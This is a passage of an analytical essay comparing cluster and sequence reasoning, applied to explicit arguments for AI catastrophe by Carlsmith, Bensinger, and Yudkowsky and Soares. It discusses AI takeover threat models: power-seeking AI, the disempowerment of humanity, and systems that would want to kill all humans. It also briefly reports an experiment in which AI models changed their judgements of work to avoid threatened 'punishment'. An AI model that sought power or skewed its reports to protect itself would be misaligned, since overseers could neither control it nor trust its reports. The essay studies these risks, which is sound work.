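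Karnofsky argued that such errors usually make an unusual plan look better than it is, because people overlook things that could go wrong. This is a good reason for caution about a plan that needs every step to succeed. It applies less clearly to forecasts of a disaster, because a forecaster can also overlook other routes to the disaster or set the probability of each step too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

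Karnofsky also argued that people cannot always correct their own errors by adjusting their estimates. He imagined a drunk person who works out that jumping from a height would have excellent results. The person could lower the estimate to allow for being drunk, but would still be drunk when deciding how much to lower it. A firm limit on what such reasoning can justify is safer. The comparison fits most sober people less well, though Karnofsky thought it easy to overestimate one's own rationality.

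He also expected much of the effect of charitable work to come from factors nobody had thought of. A calculation can't include these directly, but expert opinion may indicate which way they would point. Similarly, amateur investors should usually doubt their own stock tips, however convincing, because many better-informed people have already looked at the same companies. Karnofsky also appealed to Philip Tetlock's research on expert prediction and to forecasting systems that combine several models. If one model in such a system differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, he wrote, it would probably contain a coding error.

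These arguments are strongest when the outside views are informed. An expert's silence is some evidence about arguments they have considered, but very little evidence about a question they have never examined. This problem later became central to Karnofsky's views on AI.

### What sequence thinking does better

Although he preferred cluster thinking for the final choice, Karnofsky believed the world needed more sequence thinking. He thought most people stay too close to what seems normal. Someone who sets conventional wisdom aside for a while and follows a chain of reasoning can reach ideas that nobody would get by averaging existing opinions. An explicit model also stops people from treating a problem that affects a million people as if it affected a hundred.

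A written chain of reasoning is also easier to criticize. Cluster thinkers often cannot say which past experiences they are drawing on or how much weight they give each one. When asked for a reason, they may give one unconvincing example, and their listeners may conclude they have nothing better. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had helped more by forcing staff to explain and debate their views than by showing that some top charities were better than others.

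In Karnofsky's experience, sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply. Cluster thinkers tend to have reasonable opinions from the start and improve less with study. A chain of reasoning can also become robust if someone investigates every link, as engineers do, and its conclusion should then decide the matter. Karnofsky said he had underestimated several ideas because he had not realised how much work lay behind them. One was the view of effective altruists concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying.

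He used sequence thinking to explore and cluster thinking to choose. He made some exceptions for novel ideas, which he thought were usually flawed but often contained something important. Supporting an organisation built on such an idea can be worthwhile if the organisation will test and improve it, even when cluster thinking suggests the idea is wrong as it stands.

### Does a cap violate expected-value reasoning?

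Robert Wiblin, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, objected with a variation on the two charities. In his version, people believe that the solar system is all there is, and Charity B already gets the highest possible mark for the size of its potential benefits. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. Charity B's mark can't rise any further, so the donor still prefers Charity A by about the same margin. Wiblin thought that cluster thinking might fail less often than sequence thinking but fail in the cases that matter most, and so do worse on average. He also recognised that someone who uses only sequence thinking can become fanatical about one enormous number.

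Beckstead gave a more ordinary example. Suppose several confident considerations, such as avoiding rudeness and following company policy, favour an action, but one uncertain consideration against it is that it might cause a nuclear meltdown. A sensible rule should give the possible meltdown decisive weight. Karnofsky replied that an argument's certainty limits its weight but doesn't fully determine it. In his view, a moderately certain argument can carry a lot of weight if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can carry overwhelming weight. Only extremely uncertain arguments must always carry little weight.

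His fuller reply was that a cap can follow from expected-value reasoning when done properly. He treated each model's estimate as an uncertain measurement of what a better-informed version of the model would say. If the errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

Here e is a model's estimate of an action's value and u is its uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose experience with ordinary charities suggests a value of 1, with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative calculation gives 1,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000. The combined estimate is about 1.001. If the speculative figure and its uncertainty both rise to a million, the combined estimate is even closer to 1.

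But the formula caps the combined estimate only when uncertainty grows fast enough along with the claim. If the speculative figure rises to a million while its uncertainty stays at 1,000, the combined estimate is about 2, and at a billion it is about 1,000. Beckstead also showed that the formula can give odd results. Combining an estimate of 1,000, give or take 10, with one of 10,000, give or take 100, yields about 1,089. Karnofsky defended this answer because the first estimate is much more precise. Cotton-Barratt thought that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is badly wrong, and the truth probably does not lie between them. Karnofsky himself said the formal model was very poorly suited to making decisions.

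The reply works best when someone hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, feels too unsure to give this a probability below one in a million, and mistakenly concludes that the donation is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. Karnofsky pointed out that this person has moved from confusion to near-certainty about an astonishing conclusion. Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a vast benefit in return for a small payment, has the same structure. Karnofsky said he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would refuse a stranger who merely claimed to offer one.

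That answer also shows when the cap should not apply. In Wiblin's example, the size of the universe is well established, and the doubt is about whether the charity makes colonisation more likely. If the donor has good reason to think the charity raises the odds by at least some small amount, discovering that the universe is larger should make a large difference. If the donor has no idea whether the charity helps or harms, a larger universe increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Karnofsky allowed for this by supporting long shots whose odds are robustly above some useful level, even if nobody can state them exactly. A cap is therefore a serious obstacle to an argument that AI catastrophe has a tiny, unknown probability but enormous stakes, but a much smaller one if several well-tested models put the probability above, say, 5 percent and also suggest that something can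 be done.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

Karnofsky's opinions on AI show him using the method both before and after he named it. GiveWell (2010) reported on its blog that he believed AI carried enormous risks and potential benefits, but did not think the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a strong choice for donors. He set out his reasons at length two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

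The institute wanted a theory of how to give a vastly superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive" than it seemed. He argued that the theory would matter only if highly general AI arrived in a sudden jump, because gradual improvements in specialised AI systems might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. It would also matter only if an AI's intelligence and its goals were separate problems. Karnofsky noted that in practice programmers often judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they find helpful. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

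Karnofsky's first objection was that if the institute built and launched an all-powerful AI that it believed to be Friendly, the result would be disastrous with a probability of over 90 percent. This estimate was about the institute's central concept, not about AI catastrophe. His second objection was that the institute ignored a safer design, a "tool" AI that would work out possible actions and show them to people, as Google Maps does with routes, instead of carrying them out as an "agent" would. He also considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause.

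The rest of the critique relied on outside evidence. The institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky rejected the argument that the institute's goal was important enough to justify support even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that its leading figures rejected it too. So some of the reasons for his decision did not depend on the flaws he saw in the institute's chain of premises.

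By 2016 he was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and had made AI risk a priority. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explained that the most important question in his earlier thinking had been why so few people with relevant expertise shared MIRI's concerns. He had assumed that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and his best guess was that they had in mind the distinction between tools and agents.

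After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. These people's colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In a transcript from January 2014, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, he still considered extinction risks very improbable in general. He later said this conversation helped persuade him that MIRI's staff were not relying on tiny probabilities. They generally expected to be able to argue that key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 or 10 percent.

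The largest change followed the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 reinforced his impression that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

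Technical developments also weakened his second objection. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made a system's reasoning look harder to inspect. He also came to expect transformative AI sooner and thought MIRI had become better run.

In cluster terms, an outside view that had counted heavily against AI work lost most of its weight. The lack of endorsements, the subject's reputation for silliness and the supposed counterarguments all depended on one assumption, that qualified people had examined the question and rejected it, so they were less independent than they had seemed. A cluster thinker has to look for such shared premises in the reasons for doing nothing as well as the reasons for alarm. Karnofsky was recalling a period when his social and professional circles were also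 changing, and he acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

He also became readier to trust explicit arguments. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that simple logical arguments with surprising implications usually deserve serious attention until someone finds a flaw. He had come to this view partly because he had read about Jeremy Bentham, whose simple utilitarian reasoning led him to support equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people did. Karnofsky still thought it unwise to act on an argument that seemed logical without investigating it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless.

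### Recent uses of the distinction

GiveWell still uses the distinction. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responds to critics who want GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly. GiveWell plans more routine checks of how much its results depend on particular inputs, but it also defends cluster thinking as a better way to handle unforeseen factors.

People working on AI safety use these terms when they disagree about partial successes. One person may argue that a new safety law is useless unless researchers also solve some harder technical problem. Another may reply that the law could help in ways the first person's model leaves out, and call this cluster thinking. But a sequence thinker could add those ways to the model. The two people then disagree about whether the model omits a way the law could help, and they can settle that without a cap or a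 vote between models.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* takes a related approach to European policy, though it doesn't use Karnofsky's terms. It considers twenty policy options against five possible futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement, and warns governments against betting heavily on any one of them. Like a cluster thinker, a government using this method can choose a policy without first settling which forecast is right. However, the five scenarios are different ways the world could go, whereas Karnofsky's models are different ways of judging the same choice and can all be partly right. Testing a policy against several scenarios also doesn't limit how much the worst one should count. A government that thinks one scenario could end in human extinction still has to decide how much it would give up in the other four to protect against it.

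## The case for one explicit argument

Karnofsky preferred to weigh several models when choosing what to fund, but he agreed that critics can examine a written chain of reasoning more easily. Suppose a town wants to know whether its dam will fail this winter. One resident points out that the dam is old, that a similar dam failed in the next valley and that the builder had a poor reputation. An engineer offers a single argument instead:

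- There is a 20 percent chance of very heavy rain.
- If it comes, there is a 10 percent chance that debris will jam the spillway gate.
- If the gate jams, there is a 50 percent chance that the water will rise over the top.
- If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the dam will give way.

Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.5 percent chance of failure. The resident may be right to worry, but it's hard to say what the town should check. With the engineer's argument, someone can look at the gate. If it has already rusted shut, the 10 percent becomes 100 and the chance of failure rises to 5 percent. Anyone who thinks the engineer is wrong has to dispute a particular step. The argument also shows how the steps depend on each other, because the engineer estimated the chance of a jam during heavy rain, not on an average day. The resident's reasons may also be connected, for instance if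 both dams had the same builder, but a list doesn't show whether they are.

### Unnamed's objections and Sinick's replies

The LessWrong commenter Unnamed, who doubted that people could collect weak arguments fairly, argued for using a few strong arguments by giving a list of weak ones, the form Sinick had recommended. Sinick first replied that there was "no royal road to rationality" and that he had not switched to using many weak arguments in every case. He then answered Unnamed's points one by one in a follow-up post.

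Unnamed's first worry was motivated search, since people can easily think of weak arguments for whatever they favour but can't make an argument rigorous just by wanting it to be. They can also dismiss an opponent's weak arguments more easily than a strong one. Sinick called this a genuine weakness, though a smaller one than it seems. He meant people to list weak arguments for both sides and compare them, and he expected the arguments for the false side to be weaker in general. Doing this helps people who forgot to consider the other side, but it does little for people who judge its arguments too harshly.

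Unnamed also worried about one-sided exposure. Someone who lives among Blues will hear many weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones. If the Greens are right on some issue, this person is more likely to notice by comparing the best argument on each side than by counting arguments, because the comparison requires finding only one good Green argument, while a fair count requires finding most of them. Sinick accepted this as a serious weakness and recommended using both approaches together.

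He said the same about hidden dependence. Unnamed gave the example of several studies that support a claim from different angles, almost all by the same four researchers. In his second example, someone who knows little about nutrition reads one book by the writer Gary Taubes and comes away with many arguments for low-carbohydrate diets. Learning that the researchers or Taubes were unreliable would weaken every argument in the set. Another commenter complained that two of Sinick's arguments about quantitative degrees were not independent either, and someone replied that nobody could give independent arguments by such a strict standard. Strict independence is rare, so it is more practical to ask how much a set of arguments overlaps.

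A list of arguments can also hide how they combine. Suppose a claim depends on five independent considerations, each 50 percent likely, and new evidence halves the probability of one of them. If any one of the five is enough, the claim's probability falls only from 97 to 95 percent. If the claim needs all five, its probability halves, from 3.1 to 1.6 percent. Unnamed thought the new evidence would appear on a list as "a weak argument against the claim" in both cases. A commenter correctly objected that moderate evidence against one necessary condition is moderate evidence against the whole conjunction, but a person has to know that the condition is necessary before giving the evidence its proper weight.

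Sinick replied that people often can't tell whether a case is conjunctive or disjunctive, so a single explicit argument has less of an advantage here than one might think. He cited Karnofsky's objection that the Singularity Institute's scenario was more conjunctive than it appeared. This example partly supports Unnamed, though, since Karnofsky could look for hidden conditions only because the institute had described a fairly definite scenario.

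Unnamed suggested that the few strongest arguments usually provide most of the support. Sinick replied with his point about how many weak arguments people can keep in mind, but that point better answers another reader's complaint that long lists are hard to handle. Whether Unnamed is right depends on how unequal the arguments are. If the odds start at 1:10 and five independent arguments multiply them by 16, 4, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, the two strongest raise the probability from 9 to 86 percent, and the other three add only about 6 points. If ten independent arguments each multiply the same starting odds by 1.5, any two raise the probability to just 18 percent, and all ten raise it to 85 percent.

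Sinick and his critics disagreed less than the title of his post suggests. He said he had shown that many weak arguments can justify confidence when there are no strong arguments on the other side. A commenter proposed a similar rule, that weak arguments tend to lead to accurate conclusions when there is no coherent strong one. So how far we can trust weak arguments about AI depends largely on whether anyone has a strong one.

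### When a list of arguments is evidence

Motivated search and one-sided exposure are both selection problems. A list of arguments is evidence for a claim only if a list that good would have been harder to find had the claim been false. To judge this, a reader has to know how hard the author searched.

Suppose an advocate looks at various aspects of a question, hoping that each will provide a presentable argument. Each has a 50 percent chance of doing so if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false, independently of the others. The advocate then publishes six arguments. Their combined likelihood ratio depends on what the reader knows about the search:

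| What the reader knows | Effect on the odds of the claim |
|---|---|
| The advocate looked at 6 aspects, and all 6 provided an argument | Multiplied by 21 |
| The advocate looked at 20 aspects, and at least 6 provided an argument | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| The advocate looked at 100 aspects, and at least 6 provided an argument | Almost no change |
| The advocate looked at 20 aspects, and exactly 6 provided an argument | Divided by 5 |

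The six published arguments could be identical in every row. In the last row they count against the claim, because if the claim were true, there would have been ten on average. So a reader who sees ten arguments for AI catastrophe learns little from their number alone. It would help to know how many arguments a determined writer could have produced for a similar fear that turned out to be groundless.

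An explicit argument can avoid the selection problem if the conclusion follows from the premises and readers can check every premise for themselves. It then doesn't matter how long the author searched for the argument or why, just as a mathematician's bias doesn't make aproof invalid. But readers can't check a premise about future AI systems the way they check a step in a proof. They have to judge it from the reasons the author gives, which the author may have selected. Selection can therefore still affect each premise, though readers can at least see which premise it affects.

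### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, gave one of the most detailed explicit arguments for AI catastrophe. He began with the common comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate humans control, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. He found it suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans will have a lot of control over how they build AI. He used the comparison as background and focused on a more specific argument.

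The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. And they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The labels in the table come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

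| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
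| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The fifth premise describes a permanent loss of human control, so people who count that as the catastrophe can use the 5.4 percent probability of the first five premises.

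Carlsmith based the first probability on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave Incentives 80 percent because planning and strategic awareness seemed useful for many tasks, but he allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. He expected perfect alignment to be very hard when he estimated Alignment difficulty. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, especially since developers will test for problems and face legal and financial consequences if they miss them.

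If alignment proves difficult, he thought some less responsible developers would probably deploy dangerous systems anyway and pressure others to follow. But he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. A trillion dollars of damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity, so he gave the step from one to the other only a 40 percent chance. He said he had not thought much about the final premise.

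He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, but gave them because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to tell what two people disagree about. He also treated the total as a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such scenarios. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the argument for focusing on how people might avoid catastrophe instead of how they might reach lasting safety, which may make everyone's estimates too low.

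Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own argument. The first was that specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. The second was that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it. The second doubt is Unnamed's point about Blues and Greens, which also applies to someone defending a single argument. Carlsmith tried to allow for it in his numbers but found this difficult.

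In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent. The note has no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it what changed, and the argument loses much of the value of being explicit. Raising either Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment from 40 to 80 percent would double the total, but these are very different changes of mind.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes a version of Carlsmith's report that is less than half as long. It has the same six premises, and Carlsmith again put the risk above 10 percent. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises but accepts his other 2021 figures would also get about 10 percent.

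### Where forecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to estimate the same six premises. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their overall estimate, completed in May 2023, was 1 percent, compared with his original 5 percent. Those two numbers don't show whether the superforecasters thought dangerous AI was far off, thought alignment was easy, or doubted some other premise.

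The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them 80, 90 and 58 percent. Multiplying these gives a 42 percent chance that all three are true, twice his figure. They gave Power-seeking only 25 percent, which brings their cumulative probability to 10 percent, close to his 14. Almost all of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that this would grow into the disempowerment of humanity at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5. They also gave only 40 percent to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

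People who want to settle the disagreement should therefore study whether governments and companies could regain control after a very costly AI failure. A list of arguments for and against catastrophe would probably not have identified this question. The exercise also raised a doubt about the method, because the superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when asked for the overall probability. Either the steps or the direct estimate must be off.

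Carlsmith changed his view only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions. He thought the last premise was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives little authority. He also suspected that people often agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight to give them, which is harder to argue about. Breaking the argument into premises showed where he and the superforecasters disagreed, but it couldn't settle how to weigh the evidence for those premises.

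Philosophers can direct their objections in the same way. Thorstad mentions critics who doubt that anyone will build powerful enough systems by 2070, and others who deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. He himself objects to instrumental convergence, which he identifies as a leading source of support for both Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking. He argues that power may be useful for many goals without agents being willing to disempower humanity to get it. A table in an appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches claims about misaligned goals and power-seeking to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which premise each body of evidence supports.

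Thorstad's objection also shows how to deal with a shared premise in a chain. Someone who accepts it should lower both probabilities, and halving both would cut Carlsmith's original total to 1.3 percent. That cut may be too large, because the Power-seeking figure assumes that alignment has proved difficult, which makes instrumental convergence more likely. Thorstad restates the premises without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This makes them easier to discuss one at a time, but multiplying the probabilities of the restated versions would wrongly count the doubt about whether APS systems will exist several times.

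### Bensinger's five premises

Rob Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* in 2023 to meet David Chalmers's request for explicit premises. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In shortened form, the premises are:

1. **Instrumental pressures.** Without breakthroughs in alignment, systems of this kind that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
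2. **Value loading.** Without such breakthroughs, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. **High early capabilities.** Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early systems powerful enough to understand their situation and to kill all humans if they want to.
4. **Conditional ruin.** If these breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, and the first three premises are true, early systems will very likely kill all humans.
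5. **Inadequacy.** The breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. "Early" usually means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year. The conclusion covers only extinction, although Bensinger thinks it matters more that these systems would probably not replace humanity with anything of value.

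Bensinger asks only what will happen once such systems arrive, so unlike Carlsmith he does not have to predict when they will. He also states his premises in words instead of numbers, describing the first three as "a strong default", which makes it harder to see how much doubt builds up. If each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent.

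Bensinger divides the premises further, and supports the first with three claims. He argues that STEM-level AGI will act in a goal-directed way by default, and that killing all humans would serve most goals if there were an easy and reliable way to do it. These two claims describe what would happen if careless people built such systems. The third concerns the most careful developers, who might use AGI for a "pivotal act", an action that stops other AI systems from destroying the world. Bensinger thinks even they would probably fail to remove the dangerous incentives from a system capable of such an act.

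He says that many of the supporting arguments apply to several premises, so where he lists them is somewhat arbitrary. For example, developers might try to build a mild system that doesn't pursue any goal too hard. He discusses the obstacles to this under instrumental pressures, but one of them is that the system would have to want to stay mild, which is a problem of value loading. Similarly, he argues that because human values are complex and fragile, developers can't give an AI all of them, and that it is also harder to give an AI just enough of them for safety, or a limited task that would protect the world. If the claim about human values is wrong, several parts of the case weaken at once. These connections appear only in the arguments under the numbered premises.

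### What an explicit argument is for if its author doesn't rely on it

Bensinger calls the real reason for expecting ruin "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and he had already listed ten of his reasons in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Some correspond to parts of the later argument, such as instrumental convergence and the difficulty of seeing what current AI systems are doing internally. Others are more general, such as his views that complex, novel software usually fails in ways its developers did not expect and that most people are not taking the danger seriously. He wrote that each difficulty could probably be overcome, but that together they make the situation look very dark.

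He also answered a critic who raised the usual problem with relying on many arguments, that an invisible error might cause many of them to fail at once. Part of his reply was that the main worry is simple enough to fit in a tweet. He argued that AI will greatly exceed human scientific ability, which will give it a decisive advantage. He added that people are not on course to learn how to aim it at the goals they intend, and that systems with other goals tend to seek control of all resources. This does not rule out a shared error, but critics have a much better chance of finding one in a few sentences than in ten separate discussions.

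An argument can be useful in this way even if its author does not rely on it. Bensinger also meant his premises to organise discussion. A critic who doubts that AI will have goals needs different evidence from one who expects governments to coordinate in time, and the premises help them explain what evidence they need.

An explicit argument is less useful for testing its author's beliefs if those beliefs rest mostly on something else. Suppose someone thinks ruin is 80 percent likely and presents an argument that a critic then refutes. If the person's estimate falls to 20 percent, the belief rested mostly on that argument. If it falls only to 75 percent, the critic has worked hard to refute something that hardly affected the belief. Authors can prevent this by saying in advance how worried they would remain if each premise were false. Carlsmith came close to doing so. He said he would feel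 a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false, and he added only a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios the premises don't cover.

A critic of Bensinger's argument might refute one claim supporting a premise and find that other claims still support it. Beckstead raised this problem about people who respond to a refutation by pointing to their nine remaining arguments. This response is not necessarily dishonest, since a belief with several independent supports should survive the loss of one. But the author should then believe the premise less firmly and check whether the refuted claim supported anything else.

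In practice, an explicit argument about AI usually contains lists of weaker ones. Carlsmith, for example, reached his 40 percent for Alignment difficulty by weighing many considerations, none of them decisive. The chain of premises helps people see which premise each consideration is relevant to, but they still have to follow Sinick's advice to weigh many weak arguments, with all its dangers, when they decide how likely each premise is.

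### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Some recent introductions to AI risk also make one main argument. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, breaks its case into five core claims. The first three are that people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals, that these systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity, and that they could succeed. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, says this article replaced one from 2022 that treated power-seeking as the main concern but did not focus entirely on it.

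The best-known example is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. They argue that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, that such systems would develop goals of their own that conflict with human survival, and that humans would lose the conflict. They also describe one way extinction might happen, but their conclusion does not depend on that scenario occurring.

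The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is its thesis, and it leaves little room for a balance of considerations. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the truth of this claim as the only question that matters. Such a definite thesis makes the book easy to test but hard to defend. To show that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares have to make each step of their argument nearly certain, whereas plausible steps would be enough to show that AI is worth worrying about.

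Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, comes closest to criticising the book for its structure, since a case that needs particular answers to three open questions can fail on any of them. Reason's reviewer, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complains of "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in their definition of intelligence. If that accusation is right, the argument would fail even if it had only one step.

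Other critics wanted better support for the premises. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writings and thought it did not fully explain some of its premises. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment at finding a "completely abstract argument" instead of a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail. Transformer's *Book Review* is more sympathetic and complains mainly that the book is a chore to read. Yudkowsky and Soares would not have resolved any of these complaints by offering ten arguments with equally thin support.

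Some readers valued having a single line of argument to follow. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes looking for a simple, clear version of a case that Yudkowsky had spread over more than a million words, and mostly finding it in his book with Soares. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* says the argument moved the reviewer towards worrying about existential risk but was not convincing, and allows that stronger arguments might exist elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented the argument as close to conclusive, but this reviewer treated it as partial evidence, as Sinick recommended for doubtful arguments.

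Changing Lanes' *Book Review* shows how someone can update on one premise without reconsidering the whole book. When the reviewer reposted it, he had learned of an experiment in which AI models judged some work positively about 74 percent of the time. The rate fell to 3 percent for the same work when the experimenters told the models that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". The reviewer did not think this proved that the models had goals, but he took it as a step in that direction. He became more inclined to accept that part of the argument, though he still had a low opinion of the book's prose.

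## Errors from multiplying steps and from adding paths

Carlsmith reached his 5 percent estimate by listing six things that all have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent and explains this by listing things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. A long list of requirements tends to make an outcome look unlikely, so part of the gap between their estimates could come from which outcome each chose to break into parts.

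There is no logical reason to prefer multiplying steps to adding paths, or the reverse, because every conjunctive case for one outcome is a disjunctive case for the other. If catastrophe needs A, B and C, for example, survival needs only one of them to fail. The number of requirements doesn't settle much either. If ten requirements each have a 99 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is still about 90 percent.

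### Silver's six stages for Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. By Yudkowsky's account, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, ending with the party convention, and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but betting on prediction markets implied 74 percent.

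Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. He described three errors behind it:

- People use the wrong probabilities. The figure for a late stage should be its chance in a world where Trump has already won the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the candidate he knew in August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing it happen.
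- People forget other routes to the outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary. Yudkowsky thought this had not mattered much in Silver's case.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for a stage will give an outcome with ten stages at most an 11 percent chance, and one with twenty stages about 1 percent, whatever the subject. A sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

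Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid extreme probabilities. The market price implied about a 90 percent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win at the convention. Those numbers would have sounded reckless without a market price to support them.

Silver's figures for the last two stages look far too low, but 2 percent may still have been a reasonable estimate in August 2015, as Yudkowsky allowed. A forecaster who gave Trump 40 percent at each of the first four stages and 74 percent for the last two together would also have got 2 percent. Sam Wang wrote in *Did data journalism lose* (Princeton Election Consortium, 2016) that Trump might still have been a short-lived candidate in July 2015, and that people could have recognised him as a serious contender sometime between then and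 January. The main fault in Silver's model was that it gave the wrong answer as Trump kept winning.

### Kaufman's reply

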